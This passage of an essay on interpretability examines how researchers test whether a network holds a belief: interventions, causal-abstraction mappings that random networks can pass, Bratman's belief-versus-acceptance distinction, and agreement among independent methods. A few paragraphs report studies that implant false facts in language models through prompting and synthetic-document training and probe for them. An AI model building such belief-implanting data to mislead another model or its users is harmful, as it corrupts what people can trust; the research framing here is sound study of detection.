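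This weakens the view that a model's reports about its own choices are always made up from the transcript. But an ordinary questioner can't plant a concept, and so can't tell which reports are accurate.

### When several explanations pass the test

Even a perfect intervention may not identify a unique explanation. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that many different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part often fitted several different algorithms.

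To apply the rule "A or B, but not both", a network could check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true, or it could look for A without B and B without A. If it contains circuits for both methods, each fully explains the output. If we remove either one, the other may keep the answers unchanged, and we might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Nanda and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Othello, since language models sometimes compensate when researchers disable one of their parts.

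The problem also arises with full-sized models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how different teams broke the same model down into features and got different results. Features that seemed to stand for one idea, such as God, often responded to much else as well.

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers choose a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. They then change a variable through the mapping and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any network can pass this test for almost any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

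Suppose a network has random weights and receives two bits, and we want to show that it first works out whether the bits match. If each of the four inputs produces a different pattern of activations, we can write a table that labels each pattern "match" or "differ". When we need to change "match" to "differ", we can use the table to pick whichever "differ" pattern gives the output we want. The network appears to pass, but only because we chose the patterns to produce the right outputs. Sutter and colleagues got a perfect score this way with randomly initialised language models on a task that required completing sentences with the right name, although the models couldn't do the task.

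Restricting researchers to simple mappings prevents this trick. That is why Nanda and colleagues' edits, which add one fixed direction per square, are more convincing than the earlier edits with nonlinear probes. But a network may not store its beliefs in a simple form, or in the terms that researchers expect. A researcher who used only linear probes for black and white discs would not have found the network's representation of the Othello board.

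### Belief or acceptance

Even if we rule out these alternatives and find a state that controls many answers, that state may not be a belief. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as a basis for action, whether or not you believe it. A defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent, draw the right conclusions from that, and keep them consistent. A belief should stay the same in different settings and change with the evidence, while acceptance can depend on what is at stake.

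Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too crude to tell belief from acceptance, because an accepted claim can also guide action, apply to many subjects and fit with other claims. They conclude that researchers need to observe a model's behaviour in many different contexts. Their argument about probes also applies to edits, because changing what the lawyer accepts would change the whole defence.

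In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, questioning revealed a difference between prompted and document-trained models that standard truth probes missed. The probes classified most implanted facts as true in both kinds of model. The prompted models also used the facts in related tasks, but they often dropped them when challenged, as someone might drop an assumption made for the sake of argument.

A stricter type of probe detected more of the implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to pick out the false ones, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones implanted through document training, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. A successful probe still doesn't prove that the model disbelieves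 a fact, because the probe may be detecting something about how the model learned it. One such probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### When independent methods agree

The best reply to all these objections is to use several methods with different weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their readings with other interpretability tools and by varying the prompt, and Anthropic recommends looking for this kind of support before trusting a description. If three methods each support a false explanation 10% of the time, all three will do so in only 1 in 1,000 cases when their errors are independent, but could do so in almost 1 in 10 when their errors have the same cause.

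Many methods that look independent share a cause of error. If researchers fit a probe to labelled statements and then edit the activations along the direction it found, a mistake in the labels affects both the probe and the edit. The J++ lens, described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, doesn't need these labels. It estimates which words an intermediate layer represents from how small changes to the activations affect the output. In early tests, it picked up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than previous versions of the lens. It reads the same activations as a probe, but its mistakes should be somewhat different.

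Questioning is more independent because it doesn't rely on interpreting the activations. Researchers could combine it with an edit by first writing down which answers should change and which should stay the same, then making the edit and asking each question in a separate branch. The questions should include some that played no part in finding the encoded belief. If the predicted answers changed together across different subjects and ways of asking, it would be unlikely that the network had worked out each one separately. Raising the stakes or offering new evidence in some branches would help distinguish belief from acceptance.

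But agreement between methods can rule out an explanation only if at least one of them would have given a different result had that explanation been true. The coin-counting device fits infinitely many sets of beliefs, and we can't choose between them by editing its counter. If we change the count from 1 to 3, its later states exactly match those of a device comparing a 75% coin with a 25% one, and also those of a device comparing a 90% coin with a 10% one.
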